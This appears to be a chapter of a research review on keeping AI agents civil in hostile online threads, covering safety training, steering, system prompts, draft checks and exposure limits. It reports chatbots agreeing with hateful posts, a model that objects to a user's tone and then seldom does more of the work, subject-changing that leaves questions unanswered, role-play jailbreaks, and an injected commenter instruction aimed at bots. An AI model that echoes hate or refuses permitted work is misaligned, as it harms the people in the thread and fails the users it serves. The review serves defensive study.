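Models can be trained or steered to resist hostile context to some extent. Both approaches make their text less toxic, and an instruction about tone takes almost no effort to add. But most of the tests used toxic sentences or requests for harmful content rather than hostile threads, and most of the models were small. Preference training, the only method researchers tested directly against contagion, reduced it by about half.

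### Teaching a chatbot to change the subject

Developers first tried removing abuse from the training data. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) explain that this isn't enough because chatbots often copied what they had just read, so a model that had never seen abuse in training might still repeat it. They kept the hostile examples and changed the replies. Whenever a classifier flagged the last message or the reply in a training conversation, they replaced the reply with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. They then trained a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Blender on a mix of these conversations and ordinary ones.

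Crowd workers used hate speech, personal attacks and leading questions to try to goad several chatbots into saying something offensive. The researchers used most of the resulting conversations, called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, to train a classifier, not the chatbot, and kept 180 for testing. Three people judged each model's replies to these 180. A classifier also checked the models' replies to 2,000 Reddit threads.

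| Model | Acceptable under provocation (people) | Flagged on Reddit (classifier) | Changed the subject on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 55.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Blender, further trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 0.9% | 66.1% |
| The same, with a classifier trained on more data | 78.3% | 1.6% | 53.2% |
| Trained from scratch to change the subject | 68.3% | 0.1% | 97.2% |

The last model scored almost perfectly on the classifier, but people rejected nearly a third of its replies under provocation. Part of the difference arises because people judged replies to harder conversations. A model trained on one classifier's labels will also tend to score well on a similar classifier.

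The further-trained models rarely or never changed the subject in normal conversations with people, who found them about as engaging as the original. On Reddit, they changed the subject in more than half of the threads. The classifier flagged only 16.5% of the human replies there, so many of those threads probably didn't need a change of subject. A model that responds to a question about train times by suggesting another topic avoids toxicity but doesn't help the person who asked.

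In the workers' conversations, the odds that a bot's message was unacceptable rose by about 15% with each message. Xu and colleagues attribute this to workers learning each bot's weaknesses. Hostility building up in the context could also cause such a rise, but that is less likely for Blender, which was trained to read at most 128 tokens, so most of the early messages would have fallen outside its context. This limit also makes the results weak evidence about a modern agent that reads a thread of 200 comments.

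### Pairs of replies from one conversation

The preference training that Wang and colleagues gave Llama used a common method called direct preference optimization, or DPO, which makes one reply in a pair more probable and the other less. Here the preferred reply, $m^+$, came from the constructive version of a discussion and the rejected one, $m^-$, from the hostile version. The researchers kept a pair only if the two toxicity scores differed by more than 0.1. The training minimises

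$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(m^+ \mid c_{\text{hostile}}) - \log \pi(m^- \mid c_{\text{hostile}})\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi(m \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $m$ after context $c$, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. (Standard DPO also compares both probabilities with those of the original model, so that training doesn't pull the new one too far away. The published formula leaves this out, though the software the team used normally includes it.)

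Both probabilities are conditioned on the hostile thread, even though an agent wrote $m^+$ in the constructive one. If each reply were scored after its own thread, the model would not learn to resist hostility, because each reply is already likely in the thread where it was written. Scoring both after the hostile thread teaches the model to reply there as it would have in the constructive thread.

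That is close to a definition of zero contagion, but it can reward replies that don't fit the hostile thread. Suppose that in the constructive version of a thread about a bike lane, someone asks what happens to the parking, and the next agent answers. In the hostile version, someone calls cyclists parasites instead, but the training still rewards the answer about parking. A model could learn from this to reply without addressing the insult, which would count as a success if measured by toxicity scores.

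The training roughly halved contagion, but the discussions were short and all came from one political forum, so we don't know whether the effect carries over to discussions about football or to long threads. The team also didn't report how the training affected the model's other abilities. The training took only about six hours on a single A100 processor, but it requires control of the model's parameters.

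### Ranking the operator above the thread

Developers train models to obey some sources of instructions over others. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system's designer trusts the source. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the more privileged one. The operator's system prompt usually ranks above the user's message, which ranks above a web page the agent has fetched.

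The first training method of this kind, from 2024, used made-up conflicts between three levels to train GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). That paper uses preference training to extend the idea to five levels. Developers are still working on the ranking because it often fails. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to a user's request and broke a higher-level rule. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a training dataset meant to strengthen the ranking in frontier models.

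All of this concerns conflicts between instructions, and an insult isn't an instruction. If the system prompt doesn't mention tone, a sneering reply breaks no rule, so the ranking doesn't apply. The ranking should help more when a commenter writes "any bots reading this should talk like the rest of us", or when the operator has set a rule about tone and the thread pushes the model to break it. These studies don't seem to have tested either case with hostile threads.

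Ranking instructions also makes a model more likely to follow a bad operator instruction, such as xAI's direction for Grok to reflect the tone of a post.

### A character that doesn't depend on the prompt

Character training is meant to give a model a particular default manner. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their assistants' characters but haven't published the full details. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released an open version and tried it on three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters.

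The researchers first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character, such as a loving or a sarcastic one. A larger model read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the statements. Preference training then made the in-character answers more likely than the small model's own. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on both.

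In one of their tests, which resembles contagion, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary assistant manner, and the character-trained model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more." The trained model would lose its character if it copied the manner of the first reply. A classifier then tried to identify which of 11 characters had written the second reply. It scored 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 is perfect. For models trained without the final stage of reflections and conversations, it scored 0.79, 0.84 and 0.66 respectively.

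So training can teach a model to keep its own manner when its context contains a different one. But the context here was only one polite reply, which influences a model much less than forty insults would. A recognisable character also isn't always civil, since the sarcastic one counted as a success when it was sarcastic.

When told to drop the role-play, the trained models also stayed in character more reliably than models given a character by a system prompt. Another language model judged the trained models' replies more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. Training the loving character lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about two points and Qwen's score on a truthfulness test by about seven. Other scores rose, including a gain of more than ten points for Qwen on a common-sense test.

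A model's character matters in a hateful thread. Maiya and colleagues describe a loving character that validates people's feelings, and a model with that character might well validate someone who calls immigrants vermin. In 2021 tests by Baheti and colleagues, the most polite chatbot also agreed the most with offensive comments. Another character, which tells hard truths and puts humanity's welfare first, seems better suited to a public agent, though it may lecture more.

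### Subtracting a direction

Steering leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its activations while it writes. Researchers find a trait's direction, $v$, much as Sofroniew and colleagues found those for emotions, by comparing average activations with and without the trait. The software then adds a multiple of it at each step:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, automate this, so a researcher only has to describe the trait in words. Researchers can use the same directions to monitor a model, so in principle an operator could watch for a rise in "contemptuous" as the model reads a thread.

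Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, got their directions from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break an activation down into thousands of possible features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They fed in a string of swear words and slurs, noted which features became active, and subtracted the matching directions while the model wrote. They could subtract them all the time, only when a prompt activated one of the features, or only at the individual tokens that activated one.

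On 1,199 difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, constant steering at the highest strength lowered the average toxicity score of Google's Gemma 2 2B to 0.11, lower than five other methods did, and the model's writing stayed about as fluent as before. GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell almost to zero at high strengths, but nearly everything it wrote at strengths of 1.5 and above was incoherent, and incoherent text is rarely insulting.

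GPT-2's scores on seven standard ability tests barely changed, even at the intervention strength that made its writing incoherent. Such tests often only check which of several given answers a model rates most likely, so they can miss a complete loss of coherence. A study reporting that detoxification "preserves capabilities" may therefore have missed this problem if no one read the model's output.

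In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, steered attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. They estimated which heads were both necessary and sufficient for toxic text, and shifted only those heads' activations towards those for non-toxic paraphrases. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on one set of toxic sentences. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, so a sharp rise means strange writing.

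| Steering of Llama 3 8B | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 heads, strength 5 | 0.36 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 heads, strength 10 | 0.23 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 heads, strength 10 | 0.01 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

Moderate steering removed about a quarter of the toxicity with little harm to the text, but removing nearly all of it ruined the text. The right strength depends on the model. Steering 18 heads at strength 5 made Mistral 7B's output collapse, while Qwen 7B's toxicity hardly changed as the strength went up. Two people rated 60 of Llama's outputs in each condition, and the share they called toxic was 24.0% without steering and 18.4% with it. That is about seven fewer "toxic" ratings out of 120, which could easily be chance.

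Both studies fed the models toxic or provocative sentences, a form of hostile context, but neither used threads with several speakers. Goyal and colleagues scored continuations of only 20 tokens. They also chose their features using profanity, so steering against those features might well stop a model from repeating slurs, but there's less reason to expect it to stop polite contempt or agreement with a hateful comment.

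### Holding the model near its usual self

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built on the persona vectors work, but aimed to keep a model in its normal role instead of removing a trait. They had three open models with 27 billion to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations. The Assistant Axis is the direction from that average to the activations of the model's default assistant. Sarcasm, pettiness and flippancy were among the traits least like the default Llama assistant, so a model that turned nasty might move away from the assistant end of this axis.

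Their method, called activation capping, acts only when the model moves too far from the assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position on the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the model is at 7, the software changes nothing. If the model drops to 3, the software adds 2 to bring it back to 5 (assuming $v$ has length 1). An ordinary reply therefore changes less than it would under constant steering.

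When prompts told the model to play a character, such as an extremist, and then asked for something harmful, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four ability tests. Without capping, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, so about a quarter or more would still have worked with capping. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same kinds of measurements, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

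Lu and colleagues followed conversations of up to 15 turns, but didn't test hostile threads. Models stayed close to their assistant persona when helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to that persona. If the same were true of quarrels, the comment an agent is answering would matter more than the earlier comments in the thread. That would fit the experiments with short reply chains, in which hostility faded sooner when agents read only the comment they were answering.

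Requests to write in a particular voice also caused drift, including one to make a text "rougher, more ironic". Because the axis measures distance from the assistant rather than harm, capping also pulls the model away from harmless roles, which may frustrate operators who want an edgy character. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave many more harmful answers.

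### Telling the agent to keep its own tone

The easiest control to add is a few lines in the system prompt, for example: "Write calmly and plainly, whatever the tone of the thread. Don't repeat insults. If a comment is hateful, don't agree with it." Operators who use a model through a company's service often can't do much else to the model itself.

Instructions about tone clearly affect a model's replies, but the best evidence comes from instructions that made replies more toxic, as with Grok and the simulated discussions by Tsirmpas and colleagues. Removing a line that tells an agent to match or react to hostility is an easy improvement. There is less evidence that telling a model not to match or react to hostility protects it.

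In 2020, the Facebook team trained a 400-million-parameter model to write in a style named by a label, such as "calm" or "hostile". On Reddit threads, a classifier flagged 3.8% of the replies in the calm style, against 16.1% with no label. But in the provocative conversations, people judged 60.0% of calm replies acceptable, compared with 62.2% without the label. For hostile replies, the figure was 21.1%. One likely reason the calm style didn't help in these conversations is that a calm reply can still agree with an offensive remark. When a user called old people gross, the unprotected Blender replied, "Old people are gross, I agree." This is why the sample instruction above has a separate sentence about agreement.

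Models can also follow their instructions less well as a conversation grows, as several studies reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found. Li and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result, significant drift within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), they tested LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, so this is old evidence from an unusual setting. But *ContextEcho* (2026) also found drift in 23 frontier models during long coding sessions, and condensing the earlier conversation didn't reset it.

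The direction of a model's drift matters more than whether it drifts. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models assigned a persona moved back towards their default behavior over long dialogues, and also became safer. Such drift would return an agent that is polite by default to politeness, but it would hurt an operator who needs something stricter than the default, such as never repeating a slur even in a quotation. None of these studies tested whether a model drifts towards the tone of a hostile thread.

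An agent that answers mentions may also avoid some of this, because the software can build a new context for every reply. If the software includes the instruction each time, it has to remain effective through one long thread but not through a long history of the agent's own turns. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes the system prompt as a particularly robust anchor for a model's character, and cites reports that several agent programs, including OpenClaw, lost their system prompts when they resumed a session. It is therefore worth checking that the prompt is still in the context before blaming the model.

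### The price of resistance

A model can resist a hostile thread by refusing to engage with it, and most of these studies would count that as safe. But public agents sometimes have to discuss hatred, for instance when someone asks where a slur comes from, and steering needn't prevent this. When Goyal and colleagues asked a steered, chat-trained version of Gemma 2 2B such questions, it still explained the history of slurs and the harm they do, though it garbled or censored some of the words. They only inspected these answers by hand. Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant persona, which made some of them refuse slightly more often, but the models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

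The measurement isn't difficult. Put the same innocent question at the end of a hostile thread and of its neutral version, then compare how often the model answers it:

$$\text{cost} = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{neutral}) - P(\text{answers} \mid \text{hostile})$$

If a method lowers contagion by 5 points but raises this cost by 30, the operator has mostly bought silence.

A model that resists hostility may also lecture the user, which is a milder problem. In the tests by Guey and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected to the user's tone by the fifth message and seldom did any more of the work. Grok 4.5 usually objected too but kept working, so a model can object without stopping work. Setting a boundary is reasonable when the user is attacking the model. But in a public thread, the person asking may not be the one who was rude, and might fairly resent being lectured.

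These drawbacks would affect some people more than others. Xu and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that common hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. A chatbot trained on labels from a classifier built with such data may learn to change the subject when someone writes in that dialect. *Optimus* (2025), a method for keeping toxicity out of a chatbot during further training, is based on the assumption that classifiers are imperfect and will become outdated as toxic language changes.

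Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem for steering. Features that respond to a list of slurs would probably also respond when friends use those words affectionately, and the software would steer the reply as though the thread were hostile. Before launch, an operator could run friendly threads in several dialects through the agent and count how many it treats as abuse.

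## When should an agent stay silent, and what can a check on its draft catch?

An agent should usually stay silent when a hostile comment contains no question for it and no claim that should be corrected for other readers. When the agent does reply, a check on the draft can catch open insults before anyone sees them. But many checks score the draft without the thread, so they can pass a polite "I agree" under a hateful post and block a reply that quotes an insult to reject it.

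### Block, rewrite or ask a person

An output check runs after the model has written its reply and before the software posts it. A classifier scores the draft, and if the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the draft, sends it to a person or asks the model for another. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama, a filter of this kind roughly halved the average shift in later agents' toxicity.

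Blocking flagged drafts is the simplest option, but it can suppress more harmless replies than hostile ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts, 20 of them hostile, and the check flags 90% of the hostile drafts and 3% of the others. It then flags 18 hostile drafts and about 29 harmless ones. A person can read all 47 and approve the harmless ones, but this will delay the replies, and an agent that answers thousands of mentions a day would need several reviewers.

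Asking for a rewrite is cheaper, but it has a side effect if the model writes the new draft from the same context. Imagine that under hateful posts, 70% of a model's drafts are fine, 20% contain insults and 10% politely agree with the post. The check catches every insult and passes everything else, and the model keeps trying until a draft passes. Of the replies it posts,

$$\frac{10}{70 + 10} = 12.5\%$$

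now agree with the hateful post, up from 10%. The operator's toxicity figures would show a complete success. A redraft from a cleaned context, or with an instruction that names the problem, should do better than another try at the same prompt.

### Polite agreement and rejected insults

In an invented example, someone posts that the Roma families in their town are "filth" and should be driven out. An agent might write either of these drafts:

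| Draft | Likely result of scoring the draft alone | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| I agree. Thanks for putting it so clearly. | Passes | Block |
| They are not "filth". They are your neighbours. | May be blocked | Post |

A lower threshold would block more replies like the second without catching the first, which contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to detect.

The second error comes from confusing the use of a word with its mention. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) explains that people who challenge hateful language often have to quote it, so a classifier that misses the distinction is more likely to label their replies harmful. People mention hateful words less often than they use them, so a classifier can do badly on quotations and still score well overall. Teaching models the distinction reduced the problem.

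An operator can also score the draft again with the quoted words removed. If the score drops sharply, the draft is probably an echo. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Reddit users' counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hate speech. Removing quotations and replacing common slurs with neutral terms barely changed the average toxicity. The Reddit users were mostly hostile in their own words, whereas the assistants in Takács's tests were mostly quoting.

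### What people see when they see the thread

A check that reads the thread could in principle avoid both errors. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested how much the thread matters to human judges. Two separate groups of crowd workers labelled the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the previous comment. Three people from each group judged every comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. The comment "Great argument!" is hard to judge without seeing the post before it, which called someone "inherently stupid".

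The 5.2% figure understates the effect, because most comments are harmless with or without the thread. The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic and the group with context labelled 16, but only seven comments were labelled toxic by both. If the labels made with context are right, people who couldn't see the thread missed 9 of the 16 toxic comments, and 4 of their 11 toxic labels were wrong. Some of these differences must come from the change of judges, since two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even with the same information.

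Context can also make comments look milder. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reanalysed a set of tweets that people had labelled first without context and then with up to five earlier tweets. About 12% of the labels changed, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic, often because a swear word turned out to be friendly emphasis. One of the researchers reviewed the changes and judged that 55% had really needed context and the rest were mistakes or arbitrary choices. By that count, context really mattered for about 7% of all the tweets, close to the Wikipedia figure.

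### Classifiers that read the thread

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the thread on a larger Wikipedia collection and found no consistent improvement. Perspective did best, and its score for ranking comments rose from 79 to 82 out of 100 when they added the previous comment to its input. But each test set contained only about 30 toxic comments, so a real gain of that size would have been hard to detect.

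*Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) had more success with about 25,000 Reddit comments. Its model represents the thread as a graph of who replied to whom and learns which earlier comments matter. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed abuse and false alarms, was 76.2, compared with 74.5 for a classifier given only the comment. Joining the earlier comments into one long text gave 74.2, so the structure of the thread seems to matter. In one case, the comment was "No u", and the homophobic insult that made it abusive was three steps up the thread. Models that used only one or two steps of context missed the abuse.

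On comments that human labellers needed context to judge, the graph model was right 74% of the time and the ordinary classifier 71%. A check using the graph model would therefore still miss about a quarter of the errors that matter most here. The test also doesn't show how well the model detects politely worded agreement with hate in an agent's replies.

A large language model can also do the checking. Hickey and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to label Reddit replies using the comments above them. They asked it about each reply five times and accepted a label only if at least four answers matched. When people checked samples, 81% of the "counterspeech" labels and 91% of the "hate speech" labels were correct. A checker that recognises counterspeech could let through many quotations that would otherwise be blocked, though about one in five of these decisions would be wrong. Nouri and colleagues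 estimate that large models take 6 to 12 seconds per comment on an ordinary processor. They consider this too slow for moderating whole platforms, but an agent that posts one reply can wait that long.

The bias against African American English in training labels can also affect these checks. Nouri and colleagues list it as a limitation but don't measure it in their model. It may affect checks on drafts less, because most agents write standard English unless they quote or imitate someone. The risk is greater if the operator uses the incoming comment's score to decide whether to answer. The agent would then ignore some people more often because of how they write.

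### Does the first answer set the tone?

Aleksandric, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Social Norms*, studied 9,107 Twitter conversations from 2021 and 2023 in which a civil opening tweet drew a toxic reply. In 57% of them, nobody answered the first toxic reply directly. An agent that answers every hostile comment would therefore respond to many that people leave alone.

When someone did answer, a more toxic answer tended to be followed by a more toxic thread. An answer scoring 1 instead of 0 for toxicity was associated with a 5-percentage-point increase in the share of later replies that were toxic (coefficient 0.05) and with about 31% fewer people replying civilly. The link to later toxicity is weak, since the whole statistical model explained only 2.3% of the variation in it.

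These results are correlational. A vicious comment may provoke both a rude first answer and rude later ones, and the analysis didn't adjust for how toxic the original comment was. It also compared different kinds of answer but didn't compare answering with staying silent, so it gives an agent a reason to answer calmly but doesn't show that answering is better than silence.

Hickey and colleagues compared replies with silence among people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit communities contained hate speech. They formed 16,513 groups of three similar people, in which one person received no reply, one received counterspeech and one received some other reply. Newcomers who received counterspeech were about 2 percentage points less likely to post later in another thread in that community, while those who received replies containing hate speech were about 3 points more likely to do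 so.

This evidence is also observational. The researchers matched people on 13 characteristics, including the meaning of their comment and their past activity, but something they didn't measure could still explain a 2-point difference. People who left may also have expressed the same views elsewhere.

Within the thread, more toxic replies drew toxic answers more often, whether or not they were counterspeech. Hickey and colleagues write that toxic counterspeech increases hostility, but this part of the analysis only grouped replies by toxicity score, and heated threads would produce the same pattern. Even mild counterspeech drew toxic answers more often than equally mild replies of other kinds. An agent that challenges a hateful comment is likely to get abuse in return, and if it answers that too, it adds more hostility to its own context. Replying once and then stopping avoids most of this.

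### Chatbots that talk to people who post abuse

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade hostile people to behave better, using a randomised experiment in seven Reddit communities. The researchers invited people who had just had a comment removed, if that comment also scored high on Perspective. About 12% (893 people) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a private conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4.

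The first set of chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Some told stories or appealed to the community's rules. Many people found them condescending, so the second set used a more casual tone and asked about online behaviour in general. Hostility appeared in 29% of the first conversations and 11% of the second, while signs of self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. The new approach may have helped, but the two groups may also have differed from the start, because the invitation changed and only 9% of people accepted it, compared with 20% before.

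Over the next four weeks, the chatbot and control groups did not differ significantly in average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, further removals or how much people posted. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the Twitter and Reddit studies, though the study could have missed a small effect. Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side. The participants were also volunteers, who were probably more open to persuasion than the people who ignored the invitation.

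The experiment also provides some field evidence on contagion. The bots' prompts contained the removed comment and the whole conversation, and users were hostile in about a fifth of the conversations. In the 150 conversations the researchers studied closely, the bots never responded with anger, and people who tried to provoke them tended to lose interest. The researchers didn't score the bots' messages for toxicity, so milder changes in tone could have gone unnoticed.

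If a reply is unlikely to change how the person it answers behaves, the better reason to post it is to help other people reading the thread. Someone may need an answer, a false claim may need correcting, or the target of an insult may benefit from seeing the insult challenged.

### Limiting how much hostility an agent reads

An exposure limit counts the hostile text an agent has read and changes what the agent does when the count gets too high. After auditing Chirper.ai, Coppolillo and colleagues suggested monitoring exposure, but there seems to be no published test of whether a limit makes replies less hostile. Foote and colleagues stopped each conversation after 50 messages, but this cap applied whether or not the user was hostile.

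The simplest version would be

$$E = \text{number of comments now in the context with } s_i > \tau$$

where $s_i$ is a comment's toxicity score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The word "now" matters, because a lifetime total would restrict a busy agent without making it any safer. Saved notes should count, though a toxicity classifier will miss notes that describe a quarrel in neutral words.

The right limit isn't obvious. Ten insults in a thread of 12 comments may affect a model differently from ten in a thread of 200, but $E$ is the same for both. Assistants haven't shown a clear rise in hostility as abuse continues, so there may be no natural cutoff. In some experiments on other bad behaviour, the first example caused most of the harm, and a limit of ten would not prevent that.

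When an agent reaches its limit, the operator has three main options:

- **Reset the context.** The agent starts again with only the question it has to answer. This fails if the software then reloads the same thread.
- **Slow the agent down.** A delay gives people time to calm down and moderators time to remove comments, but it helps the model only if the insults are gone when the agent returns.
- **Withdraw the agent.** This prevents hostile replies in that thread, but anyone who wants to silence a fact-checking agent could do so by posting enough insults.

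The last problem is a reason to count each person's comments separately, so that one user's abuse doesn't stop the agent from answering everyone else. A paired comparison with different limits would show whether any of this helps.

### Leaving an abusive conversation

Some Claude models can already end conversations with abusive users in Anthropic's claude.ai app, according to Askell and Carlsmith in *Claude's Constitution*. They write that Anthropic added this ability partly out of consideration for Claude's wellbeing, which the company regards as an open question. They don't present it as a way to prevent hostile replies.

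In October 2026, Anthropic also added a rule against abusive or cruel behaviour towards its models, effective November 12 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI*, 2026). The company told reporters that it would apply the rule only in extreme cases of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). Ordinary frustration, criticism and legitimate testing are still allowed. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users (Sood, *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, 2026).

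Ending the conversation works better in a private chat, where only the abusive user loses it, than in a public thread, where the abuse may be between two other people and a third may be waiting for an answer. An operator therefore needs narrower controls for threads, such as having the agent ignore one user or leave one branch.

### One hostile comment, step by step

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step follows from the evidence above or guards against one of the errors.

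1. **Look for danger.** If the comment contains a threat or suggests that someone is at risk, send the original to a human moderator and hold the reply.
2. **Look for a reason to speak.** If nobody has asked the agent anything, and there is no false claim or attack that it has good reason to answer, stay silent.
3. **Check the history.** If the agent has already challenged this person, don't do it again. If the context contains a lot of hostility, start a new one with the question and only as much of the thread as the answer needs.
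4. **Write a short draft.** Answer the question or reject the claim, without repeating the insult unless the reply makes no sense without it.
5. **Check the draft beside the comment it answers.** Ask whether it insults anyone in its own words, and whether it agrees with or excuses something hateful. Don't block it only because it quotes a hostile word.
6. **Allow one rewrite.** If the second draft fails too, send it to a person, or post nothing if no one is available.
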